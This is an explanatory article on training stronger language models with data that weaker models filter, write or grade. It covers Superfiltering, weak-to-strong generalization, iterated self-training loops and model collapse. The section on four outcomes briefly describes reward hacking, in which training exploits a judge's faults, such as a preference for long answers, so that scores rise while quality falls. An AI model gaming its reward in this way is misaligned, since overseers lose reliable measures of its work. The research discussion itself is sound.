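# Training stronger AI models on data chosen or written by weaker ones: methods, repeated rounds and model collapse

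## How a weaker model can prepare training data for a stronger one

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and since about 2022 other language models have supplied a growing share of those examples. The most common method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate answers written by a strong one. The reverse also works, at least sometimes: a smaller, older or less capable model prepares the examples and a more capable model learns from them. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, call this weak-to-strong alignment. The stronger model can then prepare data for its own successor, and so on. Quality can rise, stall or decay over these rounds, depending on the details of the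 procedure.

### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model is trained on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and its internal numbers (parameters) are adjusted so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

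Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the question-and-answer format by continuing the same next-token training on a small set of prompts paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, and hired contractors wrote the answers.

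Preference tuning works from comparisons. A person or a model looks at two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a single number r, its reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 percent chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase the reward its answers earn, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and enough optimisation against it produces answers that score well without being good.

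Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It keeps the formula above but puts this quantity in the place of r:

β · log( p_new(answer) / p_old(answer) )

Here p_new is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, p_old is the probability that the model assigned before this training, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs only a file of better and worse answers, which a language model can produce cheaply.

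### Choosing, writing and grading

A weaker model can enter this process at three points. First, it can filter existing examples. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings decided which pages to keep. The filtering improved results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 12 percent over unfiltered text. Superfiltering applies the same idea to fine-tuning, using the older and much smaller GPT-2 to pick instruction data for Llama 2.

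A weaker model can also write new examples. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) started with a model trained on only a little instruction data. They gave it web documents written by people and had it write an instruction that each document would answer well. The same model selected the best pairs, and the team fine-tuned a stronger model on them. After two rounds, the resulting LLaMA model ranked above all other LLaMA-based models on the Alpaca leaderboard that used no distilled data. Because people wrote the answers and the model wrote only the instructions, this method limits the damage a weak generator can do.

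The weaker model's third job is grading. In InstructGPT, a reward model with 6 billion parameters graded the answers of a language model with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller grader to save computing and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

A "weak" model can mean one that is smaller, older or less aligned (less thoroughly trained to do what users and developers want), and a smaller model is not always older or less aligned. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Test results are a better guide than parameter counts to which of two models is weaker, but a model that does worse on most tests may be better at a particular job, such as sorting pages or ranking answers.

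### Why developers use weaker models

One reason to use a weaker model is that it costs less. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, against less than one cent for a judgement from a leading model. A small model costs even less. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while synthetic preference data is biased but not very noisy. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of examples, but the new model learns any bias that runs through all of them.

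Human text is also finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that between 2026 and 2032, training sets would grow as large as the whole stock of public human text. They named synthetic data as one of several ways to continue past that point.

The third reason concerns future models, because people can correct a model only where they can tell good work from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably check for safety. They studied the problem at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned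 the strong model on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's score and the score GPT-4 reached with correct labels. The method did much worse at training reward models.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model can outperform its weak teacher because pretraining has already given it a good internal grasp of the task, so the weak labels only need to indicate which skill is wanted. If that is right, a weak teacher can draw out an ability but cannot supply one that is missing. They also warn that their set-up may make the method look more effective than it would be for a model beyond human level. GPT-4's pretraining text contained many examples of human-level work on tasks like these, whereas a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

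### Origins

The idea is older than language models. Cao and colleagues trace self-training to a 1965 paper. In self-training, a classifier labels new data and then learns from the labels it is most confident about. Researchers later called such unchecked labels pseudo-labels. Choosing data with a model that needs less compute goes back at least to Lewis and Catlett in 1994, whose work Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) extended to deep learning in *Selection via Proxy*. They used a small image classifier to discard half of CIFAR10, a standard set of labelled pictures, and then trained a large classifier on the rest with no loss of accuracy. The small classifier was ten times faster to train. They attribute the result to the two models ranking the pictures in much the same order, which let the small one choose useful training examples even though it made more mistakes.

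*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for language models. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time and had it generate more. They used simple rules to remove near-duplicates and malformed entries, which left about 52,000 instructions. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them, only 54 percent were valid in every part. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. Before fine-tuning, the model had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and had not stopped at the right point. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning the format of an answer, which a model can learn even from wrong answers.

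In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to behaviour. They gave the base model LLaMA-65b five worked examples and 16 principles, such as being ethical, being candid and admitting dated knowledge. The model wrote user questions, identified which principles applied to each, and answered accordingly. The team then fine-tuned the same base model on the answers with the principles removed, so that it would behave that way unprompted. A last stage trained it to give longer answers. The resulting assistant, Dromedary, required fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, compared with about 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT. This is an example of self-alignment, in which the data and judgements that shape a model's behaviour come mainly from the model itself or its predecessors.

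### The loop

Dromedary went through the process once. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned it into a loop, which they call I-SHEEP:

1. Generate. Starting from a few seed tasks, the current model writes about 10,000 prompts and answers them.
2. Filter. The same model scores every prompt and answer, and a threshold removes the low scorers.
3. Train. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining examples produces a new model.
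4. Repeat, with the new model as generator and filter.

Each pass is called a round, and the results depend on several choices that the scheme leaves open. Developers can replace the data at each round or let it accumulate, and they can restart each time from the base model or continue from the latest one. Liang and colleagues compared these options on Qwen-1.5 72B, a model from Alibaba. Their main test was IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a word limit.

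| Set-up | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| After one round | 35.7% |
| After three rounds: restart from base, newest data only | 41.2% |
| After three rounds: continue from latest model, newest data only | 38.6% |
| After three rounds: restart from base, data from all rounds | 37.5% |

The gap between the best two set-ups is only 14 of IFEval's 541 prompts, which is weak evidence, but the three set-ups ranked in the same order on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. Discarding old data worked best here, while research on model collapse generally finds that keeping old data protects a model. In many collapse experiments, however, the human data is discarded after the first round. I-SHEEP discards the output of earlier, weaker generators and restarts from the base model, which retains everything it learned from human text in pretraining.

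The other choice is whether to use an outside signal, meaning information about correctness that does not come from the model being trained. I-SHEEP uses almost none beyond its seed tasks, because the model grades its own work. Other loops add a verifier, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem, tests that a program must pass, or a separate model.

### Four outcomes

When a training loop works, scores rise each round on tests that weren't used in the filtering, but eventually they level off and more rounds bring no gain. In I-SHEEP, the 72-billion-parameter model reached 44.6 percent on IFEval in the fifth round and fell to 42.3 in the sixth, while models of 14 billion parameters or fewer peaked after two rounds. A single test can be misleading. Between the third and fourth rounds, the large model improved on IFEval, but its score on MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions,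 dropped from 7.97 to 5.45 out of 10. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the generated data, which contained only single exchanges.

In reward hacking, the judge's scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, because training is exploiting a fault in the judge. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to long answers, for instance, the model's answers will get longer every round. The scores alone look like steady improvement, so detecting reward hacking requires a measure that isn't used in training.

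Model collapse can happen even when nothing judges the training data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the first model is fit to existing data and each later model is fit to data sampled from the one before it. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand and the model has learned this rate perfectly. A sample of 1,000 documents still has about a 37 percent chance of missing the fact. If it does, a new model that starts from scratch and learns only from that sample cannot know the fact, and neither can any model after it. Rare content disappears first, and each model's fitting errors add to those of the models before it.

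Researchers do not agree on what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some concern average error on real data (any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit), others concern the loss of variety or of rare cases, and one concerns the declining value of additional data. In one image-generation experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while a second team looked at the same figure and concluded that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped growing. At the end of 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still reported no general definition. For comparing training loops, the most useful definition is a loss of both quality and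 rare content over repeated training on model output. By that definition, a model has not collapsed if it has only stopped improving, or if it has only learned to produce output that a bad judge rates highly.

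## GPT-2 choosing instruction data for Llama 2

Choosing examples is the most limited way to use a weaker model, because the model adds no text of its own. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, to choose instruction data for much larger models. These were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Developers had usually chosen data with ChatGPT or the model being trained, whereas GPT-2 can run on a home graphics card.

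GPT-2 selects only once, from existing examples with answers that stronger OpenAI models wrote. A bad choice wastes a place in the training set, but with a single round the error cannot compound, whereas it could if a model repeatedly filtered its own text by perplexity.

### Instruction-following difficulty

The filter relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For an answer y of N tokens to an instruction x, it is:

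PPL(y given x) = exp( −(1/N) · sum of log p(each token of y, given x and the tokens before it) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were guessing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The instruction-following difficulty score (IFD) compares the perplexity of an answer with and without its instruction:

IFD = PPL(answer given instruction) / PPL(answer alone)

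Suppose an answer has a perplexity of 10 on its own and 6 when the model is also given the instruction. The example's IFD is 6/10 = 0.6, so the instruction helped a lot. Li and colleagues count such an example as easy, since the model can already use the instruction without further training. If the perplexity fell only to 9.5, the IFD would be 0.95, and they would count the example as hard and worth training on.

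If the perplexity rose to 12, the IFD would be 1.2, meaning that the answer is less likely with the instruction than without it. This often happens because the answer does not fit the instruction. The method therefore discards every example that scores 1 or more and keeps the highest-scoring examples that remain, up to 5, 10 or 15 percent of the data.

This places the most valued examples right next to the rejected ones. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) points out that if an instruction raises the log-probability of every token in the answer by only 0.01, the IFD is 0.99, a near-perfect score for an answer that hardly depends on its instruction. The score is also sensitive to wording. In one of the paper's examples, replacing "average" with "mean" in a request about four numbers made it drop sharply.

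### What GPT-2's choices achieved

Li and colleagues used GPT-2 to rank the examples in three collections. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions, made by the Self-Instruct method, with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Alpaca-GPT4 has answers from GPT-4 instead, and WizardLM has 70,000 examples with more complex instructions. They also ranked each collection with Llama 2 7B and compared the two orders by Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were 0.68 for Alpaca, 0.79 for Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.80 for WizardLM. Filtering took eight minutes with GPT-2 and 161 minutes with Llama 2 7B, so GPT-2 was about 20 times faster.

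The team then trained both students on the selected parts of the two Alpaca collections. GPT-4 compared their answers to 218 test instructions with those of a student trained on the whole collection. To get the winning score, the team subtracted losses from wins, divided by the number of comparisons and added 1, so a score above 1 means more wins than losses. All twelve combinations of student, collection and share of data selected scored above 1. With 5 percent of Alpaca, Llama 2 7B scored 1.133, or 29 more wins than losses. Scores on Alpaca-GPT4, where the answers were better to begin with, were only 1.014 to 1.078. Average scores on four standard benchmarks also rose in all twelve cases, although the 7B student did worse on MMLU in five of its six runs.

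Li and colleagues also asked three people to compare answers to 100 of the instructions, and took the majority view. For Alpaca, the 7B student trained on 5 percent of the data won on 50 instructions and the one trained on all of it won on 32. For Alpaca-GPT4 the count was 49 to 46, effectively a draw.

A random 5 percent of Alpaca, or 2,600 examples, almost matched all 52,000. It scored 0.936, with 14 more losses than wins, so most of the collection was redundant for this test. Choosing the examples with GPT-2 instead of at random raised the score to 1.133.

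### Similar results from different examples

Li and colleagues explain the result by agreement between weak and strong models about which instructions are difficult, and suggest that they agree because they learned from similar text. The rank correlations support this, but they cover the whole collection. The student is trained only on the top of the ranking, where agreement is much weaker. Of the examples in GPT-2's top 5 percent, 28 percent were also in Llama 2 7B's top 5 percent on Alpaca, 24 percent on Alpaca-GPT4 and 42 percent on WizardLM, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

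Li and colleagues repeated the 5 percent selection on Alpaca with other filters, always training Llama 2 7B:

| Filter | Rank correlation with Llama 2 7B | Share of top 5% in common | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.68 | 28% | 1.133 |
| GPT-2-large (774M) | 0.68 | 26% | 1.165 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 0.69 | 27% | 1.064 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.80 | 38% | 1.096 |
| Llama 2 7B itself | 1 | 100% | 1.303 |

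Among the small filters, closer agreement with Llama 2 did not produce a better student, though the differences were small and could be noise. Llama 2's own choices did clearly better, and they beat GPT-2's in direct comparisons at all three cuts. Agreement therefore probably helps, but GPT-2's filter worked without much of it.

Two models can agree closely on a ranking that is useless for choosing training data. On Alpaca, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B agreed slightly more about perplexity (0.73) than about IFD (0.68), yet when the team used GPT-2's perplexity to choose the data, the student scored just 0.261.

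GPT-2 and Llama 2 may instead rank the same types of example highly. Requests to write a story were the most common type in the top 5 percent of both rankings, with 117 in GPT-2's and 119 in Llama 2's. Requests to rewrite, edit or classify a sentence were at the bottom of both. The formula makes this likely because an instruction to rewrite a sentence contains most of the words of the answer and so lowers its perplexity a lot, while a request for a story gives little indication of the answer's wording. If Llama 2 learns much the same thing from any few thousand open-ended answers, the filter only has to select examples of that type.

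A later experiment fits this reading. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) scores an example by how much it lowers the IFD of related examples when a model is given it first. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top tenth by this measure and the top tenth by IFD shared 10 percent of their examples, as expected by chance. A student trained on examples chosen by a refined version of the measure nevertheless scored 1.215, against 1.198 for one trained on examples chosen by IFD.

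### Length as a rival explanation

Stories and essays are long, so the filter may be selecting mostly for length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on only the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and found this simple rule hard to beat. Li and colleagues compared their filter with random, diversity-based and perplexity-based selection, but not with choosing the longest answers. They also asked GPT-4 to rate answers partly on "level of details", which probably favours long ones.

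Long training examples seem to do more than make a model wordy, however. When *Long Is More for Alignment* made two rival models write answers of similar length, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) suggests one possible reason. It used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that the length of a text in Alpaca had a correlation of 0.92 with the richness of the features it activated. But length isn't the only thing that matters. In *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (2024), a method that chose examples for complexity and diversity beat the longest-answer rule with shorter answers.

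### Learning percentage

Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, reached a similar result with a different measure of difficulty. They train the small model on the whole collection for three passes and record how early it learns each example:

learning percentage = (P0 − P1) / (P0 − P3)

P0 is the perplexity of the example before training, P1 after the first pass and P3 after the third. If the perplexity falls from 20 to 8 and then to 5, the learning percentage is 12/15 = 0.8, so the example is easy. If it falls from 20 to 14 and then to 5, the learning percentage is 6/15 = 0.4, so the example is harder. The method groups the data by topic and keeps the examples with the lowest percentages in each group. Scoring the examples requires training the small model, whereas IFD only requires running it. A faster version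 divides by P0 instead of P0 − P3, so it needs only one training pass.

The main tests used OPT, a family of open models from Meta. A 350-million-parameter OPT model chose 10 percent of Alpaca to train a 13-billion-parameter one. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred this student to one trained on all of Alpaca more than half the time. On average, the student's win rate was 1.4 points lower than when the 13B model chose its own data. Using a larger model to choose the data improved results up to 2.7 billion parameters, but not beyond. When the selection is a small share of the data, the smallest model's choices overlap less with the large model's, so Mekala and colleagues recommend choosing with a model of at least 2.7 billion parameters in that case.

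A random baseline drew equally from the same topic groups. Students that chose their own Alpaca data with the faster measure won 54 to 59 percent of comparisons against this baseline. The measure therefore adds something beyond variety, though this comparison did not test a small model choosing for a large one. In a human study of Llama 2 7B, which also chose its own data, people preferred the student trained on 5 percent of Alpaca 58 times and the one trained on all of it 50 times, with 42 ties.

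The hardest 1 percent of Alpaca also had longer answers, averaging 547 characters compared with 270 for the whole collection. Selecting for difficulty also selects mistakes, because mistakes are hard to predict. Of the 250 hard examples that the researchers read, six (2.4 percent) were faulty, while a human clean-up of the full collection had removed 0.47 percent. One of the six answered a request for a "feature vector" with a meaningless string of digits.

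### Newer students and larger collections

GPT-2 has remained useful for selecting training data for newer models. Fu and colleagues tested a revised IFD on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They counted only the tokens that the instruction affects most, and favored examples whose scores stayed high when they added a little random noise to the input. GPT-2 could process 52,000 examples in about 40 minutes on one graphics card. Models trained on the selected 5 percent beat those trained on the full dataset by up to 5.48 points, averaged over eight benchmarks.

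Han and Huang used the original Superfiltering method as a baseline for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Models trained on the 10 percent of the data it selected received winning scores between 1.19 and 1.29 from GPT-4.1-mini. When Llama 3.1 was trained on the selected part of Alpaca-GPT4, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 47.5 to 53.4, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 40.9 to 35.5. With WizardLM data, both scores fell.

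IFD did much worse on large collections from many sources. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of a million. Llama 3 8B averaged 48.7 across their tests when trained on data selected by IFD, and between 51.6 and 54.0 when trained on each of five random selections. Selecting long examples from each topic group gave 56.2. With Qwen2 7B, IFD again scored below all five random selections, but selecting long examples this way did no better than random.

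Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, show where the losses occur. They chose 326,000 examples from 5.8 million to train Llama 2 7B. Three of their methods gave these results:

| Selection method | AlpacaEval (chat) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 43.2 | 87.9 | 47.5 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
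| RDS+ | 45.6 | 89.0 | 50.9 |

IFD gave the best chat score of the three but greatly lowered the reading score. SQuAD asks for short answers taken from a passage in the prompt. Training examples of this kind have low IFD scores because the prompt contains the answer, so the filter probably removed most of them. Superfiltering's main test was a chat comparison, which would hardly reveal this weakness.

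In both of these large studies the student calculated its own IFD scores, so a small filter did not cause the poor results. Ivison and colleagues tested small filters separately using RDS+, which compares a model's internal representation of each candidate with its representations of sample tasks of the kind the developer wants. IFD has no such outside signal. Eight students of up to 70 billion parameters averaged 61.9 when trained on data chosen by Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and 62.5 when Llama 3.1 70B chose the data. The 70B Llama 3.1 student did slightly better on the small model's choices (82.7) than on its own (82.1). Small models can evidently choose well for much larger ones if the score measures the right things.

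### Reasoning data

Reasoning data consists of problems with long worked solutions, usually written by a strong teacher model. A small model can usefully filter this data only if the solutions that suit it also suit a large model, and often they don't. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) tested ten student models from the Qwen and Llama families and found that smaller students learned more from short reasoning, while larger ones learned more from long reasoning.

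In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's solutions. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the largest teacher, ranked third of the 11 for a 14-billion-parameter student but seventh for a 3-billion-parameter one, so a filter based on what helped the smaller student would have undervalued them for the larger one. However, solutions from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus ranked last for all five students, so a small model might still be able to exclude the worst data.

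The student's own probabilities were also a poor guide to how much it would learn from a solution. Qwen 2.5 7B learned most from solutions that it found moderately unlikely, and less from several sets that were more predictable or less predictable than these. Yang and colleagues propose a score that favours tokens the student gives a low probability but still ranks near the top of its list of possible next tokens. The score's rank correlation with results after training averaged 0.86 across the five students. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) adds that choosing the steps a student predicts best discards the teacher's most valuable ones, such as an unexpected way of breaking up a problem, because they are unfamiliar to the student.

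Researchers have used small models to filter reasoning data. *SFT or RL?* (2025) used models with 2 and 3 billion parameters to score 126,000 examples of reasoning about images, then kept the 25,000 with the highest perplexity to train students of up to 7 billion parameters. The aim was to shrink the training set, not to test the filter. No study yet appears to have trained a much larger student on reasoning data chosen by a small model and compared the results with those from a random selection.

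## Weaker models writing the answers a stronger model learns from

GPT-2 could do little damage as a filter because stronger models had written the answers it chose from. When a weak model writes the answers, its mistakes go into the training data unless something removes them. Some researchers check each answer against a known solution and discard the wrong ones, while others train on all the answers and rely on the stronger model not to copy the errors.

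### Three weak answers for the price of one

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, took the first approach at Google DeepMind. They asked which of two models should write practice solutions to mathematics problems when the computing budget is fixed. Generating one token takes a model with P parameters about 2P arithmetic operations, so for solutions of equal length:

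solutions from the small model = (P_large / P_small) × solutions from the large model

Gemma 2 9B can therefore write three solutions for each one from Gemma 2 27B. Earlier comparisons had usually taken the same number from each model, which favours the larger model. Bansal and colleagues compared three solutions per problem from the 9B model with one from the 27B model at the low budget, and thirty with ten at the high budget. They kept only the solutions that ended in the problem's known answer and fine-tuned on those.

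They measured three properties of the data. Coverage is the share of problems the model answered correctly at least once. Diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The false positive rate is the share of kept solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

Suppose the 27B model solves a certain problem 30 percent of the time and the 9B model 20 percent. Three attempts by the small model have a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of producing at least one correct solution, compared with 30 percent for one attempt by the large model. If the large model makes ten attempts and the small model thirty, both almost always succeed at least once (97 and 99.9 percent), so the small model's advantage in coverage shrinks. It still produces twice as many correct solutions on average, six compared with three.

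The measurements followed this pattern. Each figure below shows the advantage of the 9B model's data over the 27B model's. For the three students, it is a relative gain in accuracy, so 5 percent would mean a rise from 40 to 42 percent.

| | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Diversity | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |
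| Student: Gemma 7B | +6.0% | +5.8% | +4.2% | +1.3% |
| Student: Gemma 2 9B | +3.8% | +2.0% | +1.5% | none |
| Student: Gemma 2 27B | +5.8% | +4.3% | +1.2% | +1.5% |

In the last row, the 27B model learned more from a weaker model's solutions than from its own, even though its own were closer to the way it already wrote.

The small model's data also contained more false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through wrong reasoning and so pass a check of the final answer. Bansal and colleagues read 50 solutions from each model and found that the 9B model's false positive rate was 7 percent higher on MATH and 2 percent higher on GSM8K. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the reasoning of the trained students, those taught by the 9B model reasoned wrongly no more often than those taught by the 27B model.

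The gain came from drawing more solutions per problem. When the team took only one solution per problem from each model, students trained on the 9B model's data did worse. When they drew thirty per problem but kept only one correct solution, the students did better than with a single draw but worse than with all the correct solutions, so coverage and diversity both helped.

However, the advantage for the strongest student may be narrow. On Functional MATH, which uses altered versions of the MATH problems, the two smaller students kept most of their gains, while the 27B student did about equally well with either teacher's data.

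### What the known answer contributes

Checking turns many mediocre attempts into fewer, mostly good ones. Without it, extra attempts add wrong solutions as well as right ones. Bansal and colleagues tested this by hiding the known answers, which left more than 65 percent of the solutions from both Gemma models wrong. Using a language model as a judge cut this to about 25 percent. With or without the judge, students trained on the 27B model's data did slightly better than those trained on the smaller model's data, so the smaller model's earlier advantage had depended on checking solutions against the known answers.

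The weaker model's data was sometimes better even without known answers to filter it. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.30 per million output tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $10.50, so the same money bought 35 solutions from Flash or one from Pro. With known answers, Flash's data improved the three Gemma students by 11 to 32 percent over Pro's, and without them it still did better. Flash's solutions were wrong less often than the Gemma models' (between 40 and 48 percent of the Gemini solutions were wrong before any filtering), and Flash had a much larger price advantage than the weaker Gemma model. However, two of the three students did better with five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem than with 35. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of bad solutions among the 35.

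Many tasks, such as ordinary chat requests, have no final answer to check. For chat, the team compared training on all 35 Flash answers to each of 5,000 instructions with training on one Pro answer to each. The 9B student's IFEval accuracy was 12.8 percent higher with Flash. IFEval only checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, so the result is little evidence of whether they were true or useful. On programming tasks, the benefit of using Flash varied with the setting.

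### The fit between teacher and student

A strong model can also be the wrong teacher for a particular student. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. They scored each student by its average win rate on two chat tests judged by GPT models.

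The largest model in a family was often not the best teacher. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than the 405B version. Gemma 2 2B learned most from its own instruction-tuned version, ahead of all the larger teachers. Xu and colleagues compare a large model's answers to a college textbook in a primary school. They propose ranking teachers by the quality of their answers, with a penalty for answers that the student predicts poorly. This ranking predicted the best teachers better than almost all the other measures they tried.

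One large teacher, Qwen 2.5 72B, was among the two best overall. Some of the differences between teachers may come from the judges. In a separate comparison, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 14.9 when trained on Gemma 2 9B's, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges marked GPT-4's answers down for being shorter. Because the students were small, the experiment mainly concerns teachers that are too strong. It gives no direct evidence that a much stronger student would learn better from a weak teacher. Bansal and colleagues' 27B student was an exception to the rule. Its own solutions should have suited it best, but it learned more from the 9B model's because there were more of them.

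### Learning from unchecked labels

Burns and colleagues trained their strong students on every label from the weak teacher, with no check. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. A student that only matches its teacher has recovered none of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60 percent.

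The experiments in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The language tasks were 22 standard datasets turned into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward modelling task, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred.

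| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Best improvement found |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with the weakest teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; over 40% when teacher and student were close | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
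| Reward modelling | About 10%; almost never over 20% | Extra next-token training on the answers: about 10–20% more |

The confidence loss gives weight to the student's own opinion. For each question, the student trains towards a mixture of the teacher's label and its own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

target = (1 − α) · teacher's label + α · student's answer

The weight α is usually 0.5. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 but the student leans towards "no", which rounds to 0, the target is 0.35, so training now pushes the student towards "no". This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. When the two models were close in ability, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

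In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, so Burns and colleagues replaced one big step with three small ones. The weak model labelled data for a somewhat larger model, which then labelled data for the next. This improved results, especially for the largest students. The method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where small steps had already shown no advantage. NVIDIA has since used a two-round chain on a much larger model, Nemotron-4 340B.

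Reward modelling matters most for alignment, because a reward model determines which answers later training encourages. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback alone would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people. They presented their improvements as evidence that progress was possible, but did not recommend using them in practice, since no method worked on all three tasks.

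### Why a student can outperform its teacher

Several of Burns and colleagues' results support their view that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has from pretraining. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. The team also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Trained on correct labels, the probe was 72 percent accurate on the original model and 78 percent accurate on the model fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. Fine-tuning on weak labels had evidently made the right answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity.

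*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops the same idea mathematically for small neural networks. The theory assumes the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so it explains how weak labels can draw that knowledge out but does not show whether a real model has it.

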